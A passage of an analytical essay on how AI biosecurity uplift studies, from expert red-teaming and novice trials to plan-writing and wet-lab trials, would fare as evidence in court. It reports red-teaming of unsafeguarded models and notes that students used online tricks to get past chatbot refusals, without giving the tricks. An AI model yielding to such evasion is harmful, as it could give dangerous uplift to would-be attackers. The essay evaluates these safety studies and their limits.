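In a red-teaming session, the expert often works with a version of the model that has no safeguards. The expert asks for dangerous help, follows up, rephrases, judges the answers against their own training and writes an assessment. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes how its scientists did this by hand, alongside the scored tests, with an unrestricted version of an earlier OpenAI model.

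OpenAI varied the method for GPT-6.2 Astra by having two leading experts in pandemic science play an adversary with no special knowledge who was looking for dangerous ideas. They used short, open-ended prompts on a version without safeguards. Overall, they concluded that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation", as Turner quotes.

A successful expert probing session can't prove that the model's answers would help anyone, partly because it has no comparison group. The expert also knows what to ask and can tell a sound answer from a confident mistake. A novice often can't do either, so even a transcript full of accurate, hazardous answers may overstate what a novice would get from the same model. Having two specialists act as beginners doesn't fully solve this, because they can't forget what they know.

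A failed session is more useful to the developer, because a model that cannot produce an idea cannot pass it on. A company would want to show a court the verdict on GPT-6.2 Astra. But two people's failure to extract something in a limited exercise does not show that a more persistent user would fail.

Secrecy also makes the exercise harder to use as evidence. OpenAI sensibly kept the details within the testing group, because publishing them could create a risk, so the public has only a one-paragraph conclusion. The state would have to persuade a judge to read the transcripts in private or to trust the experts' summary, and the *Brown* majority was unwilling to let a judge's trust in experts decide the question.

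An early and much less careful version of this evidence came from a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*). Students and instructors with no relevant technical background worked in three groups of three or four. Each group shared one computer and had an hour to ask several chatbots, including GPT-4, how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate pathogens and described in general terms how to obtain them. Two groups used tricks they had found online to get past occasional refusals, and the third met no refusals.

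Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make pandemic agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified such agents. But their methods section describes a qualitative classroom exercise, "not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments". No group worked without chatbots. The students could also search the web, and the chatbots pointed them to papers an expert would have chosen, so a good search might have found the same papers. Nobody tested whether the students could act on the information, and Soice and colleagues acknowledged that chatbots could not yet reliably guide a non-expert through causing a pandemic.

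Reports from three groups are close to the anecdotes that failed as evidence in *Playboy*. A state that quoted the conclusion without the caveat would also repeat Utah's mistake with the Surgeon General's advisory. The exercise gave researchers a good reason to run a controlled study, but none on anything like the same scale existed for this kind of test question until 2026.

### Novices with models against novices with the internet

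Some earlier uplift studies had only 8 to 10 participants. Zhang and colleagues, at the AI data company Scale AI and at SecureBio, recruited 57 novices, defined as people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The novices worked on problems from eight benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test and ABC-Bench. Some used AI models, while the rest had only the internet, without Google's AI summaries.

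Ten participants had mostly studied subjects such as English, psychology or film. They answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and the researchers alternated whether they had models, so that each person served as their own comparison. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one condition and, typically, to a single long coding task. Only these 47 took part in a randomized controlled trial in the strict sense.

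Participants with AI could use any combination of several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 became available to them halfway through. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for a multiple-choice task to 13 hours for the longest exercise.

Models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to a little over 17 per cent. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times the accuracy, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. But they label the interval as one for an odds ratio, which divides one group's odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by the other's. The two percentages imply a risk ratio, which is one accuracy divided by the other, nearer to 3.5. A state that told a judge the models made novices "four times as accurate" would therefore risk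 being corrected, although the effect is large on either measure and the whole interval lies well above 1.

Results varied a good deal from task to task.

| Task | Time limit | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| DNA fragment design (ABC-Bench) | 5 hours | 16.7% | 77.8% |
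| Screening evasion (ABC-Bench) | 5 hours | 0% | 0% |
| Long-Form Virology | 13 hours | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Long-Form Virology, a design exercise in several stages, was the only one of the eight benchmarks on which models did not help. The internet group scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suspect this happened because they gave every participant the key published paper, so the exercise tested how well people could interpret it and hardly tested whether they could find it. They had also accidentally left a required section out of the instructions. Their explanation is plausible, but it is a problem for a state. This was the longest task and probably the closest to planning real laboratory work, and if the models' advantage lies mostly in finding the right source, it may disappear for an attacker who already has it.

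Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. They scored 27.7 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test against the experts' 22.2 per cent, and 41.3 per cent on the pathogen test against 31 per cent. The experts did better on a test of molecular biology, with 32.5 per cent against 25.3 per cent. These comparisons favour the novices because they had up to an hour and a half for a task, while the experts had at most half an hour for a question.

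The models often did better without the novices. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2 per cent, almost twice the score of novices who used them. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions, models alone scored 60.5 per cent and novices with models 42.2. About half of the participants expressed uncertainty when they compared the answers of different models, and those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. So a benchmark score can badly overstate what an untrained person will get from a model, though it could also indicate future uplift if people learn to use models better. The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, where novices with models scored 27.8 per cent and the best model alone 21.1. Some participants had found questions from that exam posted online, so this result deserves less weight.

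Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6 per cent of participants with models had little difficulty getting past safeguards. This is the most quoted figure about safeguards, but it counts people whose written comments gave no indication of difficulty, which is a weaker measure. Many of the questions also avoided openly hazardous content, so a model may have had little reason to refuse.

### The trial against the courts' objections

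Scalia's first objection to the video game research, that it showed only correlation, mostly doesn't apply here, because the researchers decided who had models and when. Random assignment makes the causal inference strong for the 47 programmers. The evidence is weaker for the striking scores on the virology and pathogen tests, which come from the ten people who alternated between working with and without a model, with only about two participants attempting each question. Participants also knew whether they had a model. They earned an hourly wage with no bonus for right answers, so they had little reason to cheat but also little reason to persist with a hopeless question, and someone without a model may have given up sooner.

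Scalia also objected to small effects, but this effect is not small. His objection about what a law leaves unregulated is harder to answer. The trial compared people who could choose among several companies' models with people who had the internet without AI. It did not isolate any one model or include a group with only a freely downloadable one, so it supports a restriction on all models much better than a restriction on some. The models also date from the first half of 2025, and their successors score higher. The state would argue that the result is therefore an underestimate, while the developer would argue that it describes products that no longer need regulating.

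The study might face the objection that the California judge raised in 2012, that the research tested the wrong people. Some participants had experience evaluating language models and writing prompts, which could make them better than an ordinary beginner at getting answers from a model. Would-be attackers might be more skilled or less skilled than the participants, and they would certainly have different motives. No trial can recruit them, so a court would have to decide how much these differences matter.

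The largest gap is between injury and what the trial measured, which was correct answers to test questions. Correct answers are still a better proxy than completing "explo_e", because someone who wanted to make a weapon would need to solve laboratory problems. A court might accept proof that novices know more as the sort of beginning that Scalia found missing in *Brown*. Yet even with models, the novices got about five answers in six wrong or incomplete. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* also points out that existing benchmarks may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images of everyday laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomized trial at the laboratory bench, found no significant gain in the share of novices who completed the work.

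## Controlled trials of written attack plans

An attacker who had all the right answers would still have to turn them into a plan by putting them in order, noticing what was missing and deciding what to do about it. Researchers can study planning safely because a plan is only text. Since 2023, several groups have asked volunteers to play an attacker on paper, giving only some of them a language model.

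These trials share a basic design. Researchers recruit people, give them a scenario and divide them into groups. The control group usually has the internet, and the treatment group also has a language model, often a version without safeguards. Everyone gets the same number of hours. Experts then grade the plans, ideally without knowing who had the model. Most graders use a rubric that lists what a sound plan must contain and assigns marks to each item. The researchers then compare the groups' average marks.

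Some of these trials report uplift as a ratio, the average mark with the model divided by the average mark without it. Unlike a risk ratio, this ratio does not compare how often each group succeeded. A ratio of 2 means only that plans written with the model earned twice as many marks on average, and every plan in both groups could still be useless.

### RAND and OpenAI in 2024

RAND, an American policy research institute, ran the first trial. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) randomly assigned 15 small teams to plan an attack with the internet alone or with the internet and a chatbot. Each member could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks, far longer than participants had in the later trials, and experts then judged how viable each plan was. The scores hardly differed (p = 0.64). If the chatbots made no difference, chance alone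 would produce a gap at least this large about 64 per cent of the time. Teams with one of the two chatbots scored slightly higher than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored slightly lower.

The teams used models from the summer of 2023 with their safeguards on, and refusals hindered them, so the result may understate what the models knew. Mouton and colleagues also acknowledged that results depended heavily on who was in each team, and they wanted more sensitive tests with more models and researchers. RAND concluded in its summary of the report that the models "did not measurably change the risk of such an attack". That conclusion is too broad, because the study compared written plans and did not measure the risk of an attack. With only 15 teams, the study could also easily have missed a moderate difference.

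In early 2024, OpenAI published a larger trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students who had taken some university biology. Half of each group, chosen at random, had GPT-4 in addition to the internet. Participants wrote answers to tasks covering the stages of creating a biological threat, and graders scored them out of ten. With GPT-4, accuracy rose by 0.88 of a point for the experts and 0.25 for the students, while completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41, respectively. Part of the trial used a research version of GPT-4 that answered questions the public version would refuse, so refusals explain less of this result than of RAND's.

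None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it had made. A researcher who runs 20 tests at the usual 5 per cent level should expect about one false alarm even if there is no real effect. The best-known correction, the Bonferroni, divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests, so each of the 20 would have to meet a 0.25 per cent threshold. This reduces false alarms but makes it easier to miss a real effect of modest size. In a lawsuit, the developer would defend the correction, and the state would probably call it too strict.

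Experts gained more than students on both measures. If that pattern is real, models may most help people who already know a good deal, whereas laws and company policies focus mostly on beginners.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from this September, cites both results as finding limited evidence of a substantial gain over internet access. That is a fair account, but the models involved are now about three years old.

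### Anthropic's trials

Anthropic has published the longest series of plan trials. In 2024 it tested Claude 3 with 30 experts in three groups and found no significant uplift. A year later it tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with 8 to 10 people in each group. Participants had up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude without safeguards. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

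Plans written with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group's, and plans written with Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for both models reports that the company could not rule out the level of uplift its policy treats as dangerous, so it released Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Anthropic published the ratios without a significance test, and the groups were so small that two or three unusually good planners could change the average considerably.

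The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI developers, listed a trial of this kind for Anthropic but none for the other six, which included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

In its trial of Claude Opus 4.5 later in 2025, Anthropic changed both the participants and the task. It asked biologists with doctorates to write a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus, which is only part of an attack plan but requires much more technical detail. Ten had the model and 11 had only the internet. Those with the model scored 1.97 times as high as those without it.

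Anthropic described the next version of this trial, for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, more fully. The participants had doctorates in biology but no background in weapons or defence. They had 16 hours over three days to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Six had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6, and 12 had Mythos Preview without safeguards. The rubric was worth 96 points and included 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure.

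Participants with Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, against 6.6 for those with Opus 4.6, and their protocols were significantly better than the internet-only group's. According to one published reading of Anthropic's chart, they earned an average of 0.64 of the available marks, against 0.37 for the internet-only group, a ratio of about 1.7. *Section 2*, another summary of the same results, puts the control figure at 0.27, which would make the ratio about 2.4. The two summaries may have used different control groups, since the chart also includes the one from the Opus 4.5 trial.

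No participant wrote a complete protocol. The best attempt had two critical errors, and all but two participants made at least four. Anthropic had set an average below 1.8 critical errors as its threshold for a notable result.

Whether this counts as uplift depends on what the state has to show. The effect on marks is large and statistically significant, but neither group produced a working protocol, so the risk ratio for that outcome is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The state would argue that marks measure how far a person is from a working protocol, that the distance is shrinking, and that a real attacker could keep revising after the 16 hours were up. The developer would answer that an attacker has no grader to point out the four fatal errors, and that four make a protocol fail as surely as seven. Anthropic itself stressed that even experts would find a perfect protocol hard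 to carry out. The developer seems to have the stronger argument against a law passed today, though the state's seems stronger as a forecast.

Mythos Preview working alone averaged 4.0 critical errors over five runs, slightly fewer than the biologists who used it. Much of what the graders marked in the human trial may therefore have come directly from the model.

In a separate exercise, Anthropic gave ten biologists Mythos Preview and up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophe involving a biological agent. Outside experts judged no plan both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. Anthropic also calls this an uplift trial, but it had no control group, so the graders had to estimate the model's contribution from the finished plan.

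Anthropic's more recent evaluations have relied increasingly on estimates of this kind. For Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026, it had five teams of three people plan a biological attack. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps after testing. In chemistry, Anthropic reported significant uplift over an internet-only group of non-experts, but published no scores or group sizes with that finding. It also ran a defensive exercise on protecting a crop from an engineered disease. Six biologists, three of them experts on plant disease, each worked with a specialist in using language models. Two of the three non-experts' teams beat every expert team. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, compared with the 16 hours the teams had. No team did the exercise without the model to test that estimate.

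When Anthropic repeated the exercise in September for Claude Mythos 5.1, with five biologists, the expert teams did slightly better. The graders still could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The ranking changed between June and September, which shows how little five or six teams can establish.

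None of the human evaluations that Anthropic described for Mythos 5.1 had an internet-only group. The company says it may omit uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier, because the trials are unlikely to change its assessment. That is reasonable for a company already applying strict safeguards, but it could leave a state with no controlled trial of the model it wants to restrict. An outside assessment, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, urges Anthropic to expand its evaluations with human participants and to have independent parties assess the risks.

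### Amazon's trial of four kinds of weapon

The largest plan trial so far also comes closest to what a court might want, because it had a large sample, graders who did not know who had used the model, and a decision rule fixed in advance. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026) reports the trial, which used an unreleased Amazon model and scenarios covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. (A radiological weapon spreads radiation without a nuclear explosion.) Most of the team worked at Amazon, and others came from Nemesys Insights, a firm that also helped to grade the Beam trial described below.

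Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people, of whom over 2,000 registered and 527 completed usable work. They do not explain why the published group sizes add up to 531. Participants in the biological scenario needed at least one relevant college course but could not have completed a degree in the field. The nuclear scenario had no minimum requirement. The researchers excluded complete beginners, who they thought could not act on a model's guidance, and trained scientists, who they thought did not need it. OpenAI's figures for experts are a reason to doubt the second assumption.

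Each participant received a scenario with a target, a budget and a one-page biography of an imagined attacker. The chemical, biological and radiological scenarios aimed at 100 or more casualties, and the nuclear one concerned smuggling. Participants worked in one of three groups:

- The model group wrote a plan in six hours with the model.
- The control group wrote a plan in six hours with an ordinary search engine.
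- The revision group wrote a plan in six hours without the model, then returned for four more hours to improve it with the model.

This design separates two kinds of uplift. "Generative" uplift is the advantage of writing a plan with the model from the start. The researchers measured it by comparing the model group's plans with all the plans that people wrote without the model. "Revisionist" uplift is the improvement in the revision group's plans between the first session and the second.

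The comparison for generative uplift is sound, but the one for revisionist uplift has a serious weakness because nobody returned for a second session without the model. People who spend four more hours on a plan will usually improve it whatever tools they have, so the gain on revision combines the model's help with the effect of extra time.

#### Grading and the decision rule

The model appeared under a false name, and staff removed signs of model use from the plans, such as a remark that the model had suggested something. Two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism, security or organised crime graded each plan, and more graders joined them if the scores were far apart. They scored the accuracy and completeness of each step on 11-point scales, and estimated the percentage chance that each step would succeed, that the plan would lead to a weapon's release, and that it would cause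 the intended harm.

Gupta and colleagues decided in advance what would count as material uplift. The improvement on at least one measure had to be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and at least a tenth of the measure's range, which is ten percentage points on an estimate from 0 to 100. Both conditions had to hold for generative uplift and for revisionist uplift.

A rule like this answers some of the objections in *Brown*. The size requirement prevents a tiny but statistically reliable difference from counting, and fixing the rule in advance makes it harder to pick a favourable result afterwards.

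#### Results

| Scenario | Participants | Material uplift | Share rated expert-level, with the model | Estimated chance of delivery, with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 137 | No, but some gain on revision | 69% | 11% |
| Biological | 139 | No | 19% | 7% |
| Radiological | 120 | Yes | 68% | 23% |
| Nuclear | 135 | No | 26% | 8% |

The last column gives the lower of two average estimates, one from the technical experts and one from the security specialists.

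In the chemical scenario, technical marks showed no uplift. Marks for the practical, non-scientific side of the plans rose when people revised them with the model, but that comparison lacked a proper control. The biological scenario, the one closest to the hypothetical law, caused the least concern. A state defending a law limited to biological weapons would therefore have to explain why the largest trial found no material uplift in biology.

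Nearly seven in ten ratings in the chemical scenario judged the model's help equal to an expert's, yet the technical quality of chemical plans did not measurably improve. An expert red-teaming the model would have seen only the impressive answers. The control group's results suggest that people with a search engine could do about as well on the science, at least over six hours.

The positive radiological result is less clear than it appears in the table. The rule required uplift both in plans written from scratch (generative uplift) and in plans revised with the model. Gupta and colleagues describe the significant technical gain in the radiological scenario as generative, and they recommend investigating only that gain. They also report that in at least one scenario the two kinds of uplift were significant in opposite directions. In their summary, they call the radiological result "slightly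 above" the threshold. A developer's lawyer would question whether it met the stated rule.

The rule could also miss real uplift. Technical experts gave the biological plans written with the model an average 7 per cent chance of leading to a release. Even if the plans written without it had no chance, the difference would be 7 points, short of the ten required. A model that doubled the chance from 3.5 to 7 per cent would have a risk ratio of 2 and still fail the test on that measure. Other measures, such as accuracy, had room to improve by the required amount, so the biological result isn't meaningless. But the rule was least able to detect a change on the measures closest to actual harm. A state that cared about a small chance of a catastrophe would have good reason to prefer a ratio for those measures.

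Gupta and colleagues added a reliability test, which compared the odds of success for plans written with the model with those of past plots. The threshold for delivery was 7 per cent for radiological weapons and 55 per cent for chemical ones. The radiological plans passed partly because so few earlier plots of that kind had led to a release, which kept the threshold low. The test had no control group, so plans written with a search engine might have passed it too.

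Before releasing the model, Amazon responded to the radiological finding by adding training examples aimed at the weaknesses the trial had exposed and updating the filter that screens requests and answers. In a follow-up test under the same rules, the model no longer crossed the thresholds, although the paper reports no participant numbers for that test. Companies intend uplift trials to work this way, but the fix also makes the trial harder for a state to use, because Amazon can say that it solved the problem without a law. The state could answer that another company might not have looked for the problem.

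### Beam against a model already available

A developer that lets anyone download its model has reason to ask whether the model adds anything to those people can already download. Reflection tested this for its model Beam in the *Beam* report, published in November 2026. It gave ten people Beam and ten people Kimi K3, a newer model in the downloadable Chinese Kimi series, without telling them which they had. None had studied science or technology or had more than an undergraduate education. They had five hours to write a protocol for reconstructing a known dangerous virus and could use only their assigned model. The trial had no internet-only group.

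One expert marked the protocols against 14 weighted criteria. Nine of the ten participants with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi K3 scored zero, so both groups had a median of zero. The averages were 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, but one participant with Kimi K3 scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi K3 average would be about 1.1.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* acknowledges that the difference was not statistically significant and describes Beam's advantage in safety as slight, then concludes that neither model offers "material bio uplift" to novices. The trial cannot support that conclusion, because nobody worked without a model. The person who scored 56 may have been unusually able or found a way of using Kimi K3 that most novices would miss. A trial of ten people cannot distinguish these explanations, and that one participant may matter more than the other nine when assessing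 rare but catastrophic misuse.

The baseline suits the argument from *Alvarez* about what people could use instead of the restricted model. With several hundred participants and an internet-only group, Reflection's trial could have measured both how much Kimi K3 helps beyond the internet alone and how much Beam helps beyond Kimi K3.

### Why these trials cannot be pooled

A state would have trouble combining the seven trials' differing results in a meta-analysis like the one Justice Breyer cited in *Brown*. It would have to convert each result to a common unit, and the trials differ in almost everything that would have to match.

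| Trial | Participants | Task | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Attack plan, up to 80 hours each | Internet | No significant difference |
| GPT-4, 2024 | 50 experts, 50 students | Written answers on each stage | Internet | Small gains, not significant |
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | 8 to 10 per group | Plan to acquire a weapon, two days | Internet | 2.53 times the marks |
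| Claude Opus 4.5, 2025 | 21 biologists | Laboratory protocol | Internet | 1.97 times the marks |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | 6 with internet, 12 with model | Laboratory protocol, 16 hours | Internet | Significantly better, none complete |
| Amazon's model, 2026 | 527 | Attack plans for four kinds of weapon | Search engine | Material uplift in one of four |
| Beam, 2026 | 20 novices | Laboratory protocol, five hours | Kimi K3 | Not significant |

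The fall in the ratio from 2.53 for Opus 4 to 1.97 for Opus 4.5 does not show that the later model was less dangerous, because the two trials used different people, tasks and marking schemes. The marking scheme alone can change the ratio. Suppose a control group averages 20 marks out of 100 and a group with a model averages 50, a ratio of 2.5. If the graders add 20 easy marks that everyone earns, the averages become 40 and 70, and the ratio falls to 1.75 for the same plans. A rubric with many easy marks will therefore tend to produce a lower ratio than a strict one.

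Averaging the results of these trials would not help much, because the viability of a team's attack plan, the accuracy of short answers and the number of fatal errors in a protocol are different things. Statisticians can combine different scales by dividing each difference by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores are spread, and averaging the results. This works for two tests of the same ability, but here the average would have no clear meaning, and a judge could not tell which harm it predicted.

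Results from a single developer are safer to compare, but only within one trial. Participants using Opus 4.5 made 5.6 critical errors on average, while those using the newer Opus 4.6 made 6.6 on the same kind of task. Anthropic notes that the Opus 4.5 participants could spread their 16 hours over four days, while the later groups had three days. The extra day, a difference in participants, or chance could explain the gap as easily as a difference between the models.

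Some trials found uplift and others did not, but counting the results on each side would not settle the question. The trials with null results used older or weaker models, smaller samples or stricter rules, and a court would need to know which of these explains the difference.

### Grades as forecasts

Every result in this section depends on an expert's forecast, given as a numerical grade, of whether a written plan would work. No trial has checked these forecasts, because nobody carries out the plans. Gupta and colleagues accept that such judgments are "necessarily projective rather than empirically grounded", and that researchers cannot ethically remove this limit.

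Forecasters usually improve by finding out when they were wrong. A weather forecaster can check whether it rained on about 30 per cent of the days given a 30 per cent chance of rain. Someone who gives an attack plan a 7 per cent chance of success never gets that feedback, so nobody knows whether the real figure would be 1 per cent or 20 per cent.

In Amazon's trial, two groups of experts read the same biological plans and disagreed widely. The technical experts gave the plans written with the model an average 2.6 per cent chance of causing mass casualties, while the security specialists gave them 19.6 per cent. Amazon's reliability test used the lower figure, which fell short of the 4 per cent threshold. If Amazon had averaged the two panels, the plans would have passed that threshold with about 11 per cent, but they would still have missed the one for delivery. The experts Anthropic asked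 about Claude Mythos 5.1 disagreed even more sharply. On a scale from 0 to 4, two chemists rated the model's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

Scores also depend on the grading rules. Amazon asked its experts to mark each step as if all the earlier ones had succeeded, which makes the steps easier to compare but leaves out how errors accumulate. It also told them not to penalise short notes if they felt sure the writer could have filled in the detail. This is fair to people working under a time limit, but graders may give participants credit for knowledge they don't have. In the Beam trial, the experts left several key requirements out of the rubric because a complete list would have been hazardous, so a protocol could earn full marks and still lack something essential.

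These problems distort a comparison between groups less than an absolute score. If graders overrate every plan by the same amount, the difference between the groups stays the same, but it becomes biased if they overrate one kind of plan more than another. Language models produce fluent text in which, according to Anthropic's experts, speculation sounds as confident as established fact. A grader could therefore overrate a polished plan, even without knowing where it came from. A specialist might instead notice a confident error and mark it severely. No trial so far has tested which happens more often.

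In court, randomization would settle whether the model changed the grade. Both sides would then call experts to argue over whether the grade reflects real-world risk. A state relying on plan trials would still be offering a prediction, though one made by scientists instead of legislators. It would be better than most predictions, because the graders are specialists, mark without knowing the source, and give numbers that others can dispute. It would also be more systematic than the affidavit the Court accepted in *Humanitarian Law Project*. But a judge who followed *Brown* closely could find the proof ambiguous, because two panels differed by a factor of seven about the same plans.

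## Trials in a working laboratory

In the trials of written attack plans, experts had to guess whether a plan would work. In a wet-lab trial, participants carry out the procedure, and researchers can use instruments to check whether the cells are alive or the DNA is correct. The task is still a proxy for making a weapon, because participants make only harmless things. Few researchers have run such a trial.

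### Two pilots

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 trial in which eight people attempted basic laboratory procedures, some with a version of Claude and the others with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but noted that both groups did surprisingly well. A trial like this can hardly detect uplift, however good the model is, because people who would succeed anyway have little room to improve.

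*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, with ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab. The researchers randomly assigned five to use ChatGPT, running OpenAI's o1 model, along with the internet, and the other five to use the internet alone. The task, which took about three days, was to make ordinary laboratory bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five with ChatGPT succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

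On the first attempt, three of five participants succeeded with ChatGPT and one of five succeeded in the internet group, a risk ratio of 3. If one fewer person had succeeded with ChatGPT and one more without it, the ratio would have been 1. After a second attempt, the paper gives totals of four out of five with ChatGPT and three out of five without it. The total of three conflicts with the paper's own account, in which only one more person in the internet group succeeded on the second attempt, making two. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, for example by suggesting how to word another prompt, so the results do not show what people could do unaided.

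Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that uplift studies should not rely on significance tests. They argue that people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and that researchers would learn more by recording in detail where a model helps and where it misleads. In their own preparations, a version of ChatGPT that used video and sound kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had no red button. Observations like this could help a developer decide where to put safeguards, but a court would treat them as little more than anecdotes.

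They advised choosing a task that very few people can complete without a model, so that any uplift can be detected. The largest laboratory trial so far used such a task, but very few participants completed it even with a model.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran its trial from June to August 2025 and published it in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. It recruited 153 adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. These novices therefore had almost no practice at the bench, though many had studied some biology. The ten non-technical participants in Zhang and colleagues' study were closer to complete beginners.

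An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to a group with language models and the internet, and 76 to a group with the internet alone. Both groups came to the laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. The first group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (the filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. For the second group, the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of. This group could read online forums but not post questions, and had no access to email or messaging.

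Before the random assignment, everyone took the same four-hour course in using language models. The participants then received goals, but no one taught them any technique or told them which method to use. They had safety training, a fully equipped laboratory, and a list of available materials that included irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked.

The trial began with a warm-up task in measuring small volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that cannot multiply by itself. Together they stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. In a fifth task, participants measured an amount of genetic material.

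The researchers kept the tasks separate for safety, so participants never carried what they made in one task into the next, and nobody built a virus from beginning to end. Participants didn't have to find a laboratory or buy materials, and the researchers simplified some of the procedures. The harmless virus is also easier to make than some viruses that cause disease. All of this makes the trial easier than the real undertaking, but participants had eight weeks of four-hour sessions, which may be much less time than a determined person would spend.

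The scoring was more objective than in any trial of written plans. Two couriers collected the samples under code names and mixed the two groups' samples together, so the assessors did not know which group had produced each one. The assessment relied mostly on instrument measurements, which fluent writing cannot influence. But the participants necessarily knew whether they had a model.

One of the three funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which Anthropic helped sponsor the work. The funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it. The researchers registered their main test publicly before the trial started. A developer that cited the result in court would still have to explain why its own industry had paid for part of the trial.

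### The main result and the other analyses

The primary endpoint was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models managed it (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter of what it would have been or raising it to more than two and a half times that rate. Only nine people finished, and Active Site acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could have changed the comparison.

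| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The result surprised most of the people who had tried to predict it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a companion study in which biology experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) gave estimates before the results were known. They expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the model group to finish, a risk ratio of 2.25. The trial's planners had expected higher rates in both groups, 18.8 and 40.4 per cent.

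Trials of written plans depend on expert judgment, and these forecasts offer a rare check on that kind of judgment. The experts clearly overestimated how many novices with models would succeed. Their predicted ratio of 2.25 may still be right, because it lies inside the trial's confidence interval. A judge weighing an expert's estimate that an attack plan has a 7 per cent chance of working could reasonably take the error as a warning that specialists overestimate what beginners can do in the laboratory.

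The trial's best evidence of uplift comes from the cell-growing task, but its statistical significance depends on which participants are counted. Among all 153 participants, 68.8 per cent of those with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without (P = 0.059, just above the usual 5 per cent threshold). Among the 128 who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent (P = 0.025, below the threshold).

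The researchers registered a statistical plan for both analyses while the trial was running, before they learned who had been in which group, but they planned the second only as support for the first. Leaving out people who dropped out or missed sessions weakens the protection that random assignment gives, because people who finish the trial with a model may differ from those who finish without one. The test was also one-sided, meaning that it looked only for a benefit from models and not for harm. A two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.05. The researchers did not correct for testing several tasks, reasoning that each measured a different skill. With a Bonferroni correction for the four tasks after the warm-up, the significance threshold would have been 0.0125, and neither result would have met it.

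People with models also did better by other measures of the same task, succeeding at growing cells about six days earlier and in fewer attempts. The researchers had listed time to success in advance as an exploratory measure.

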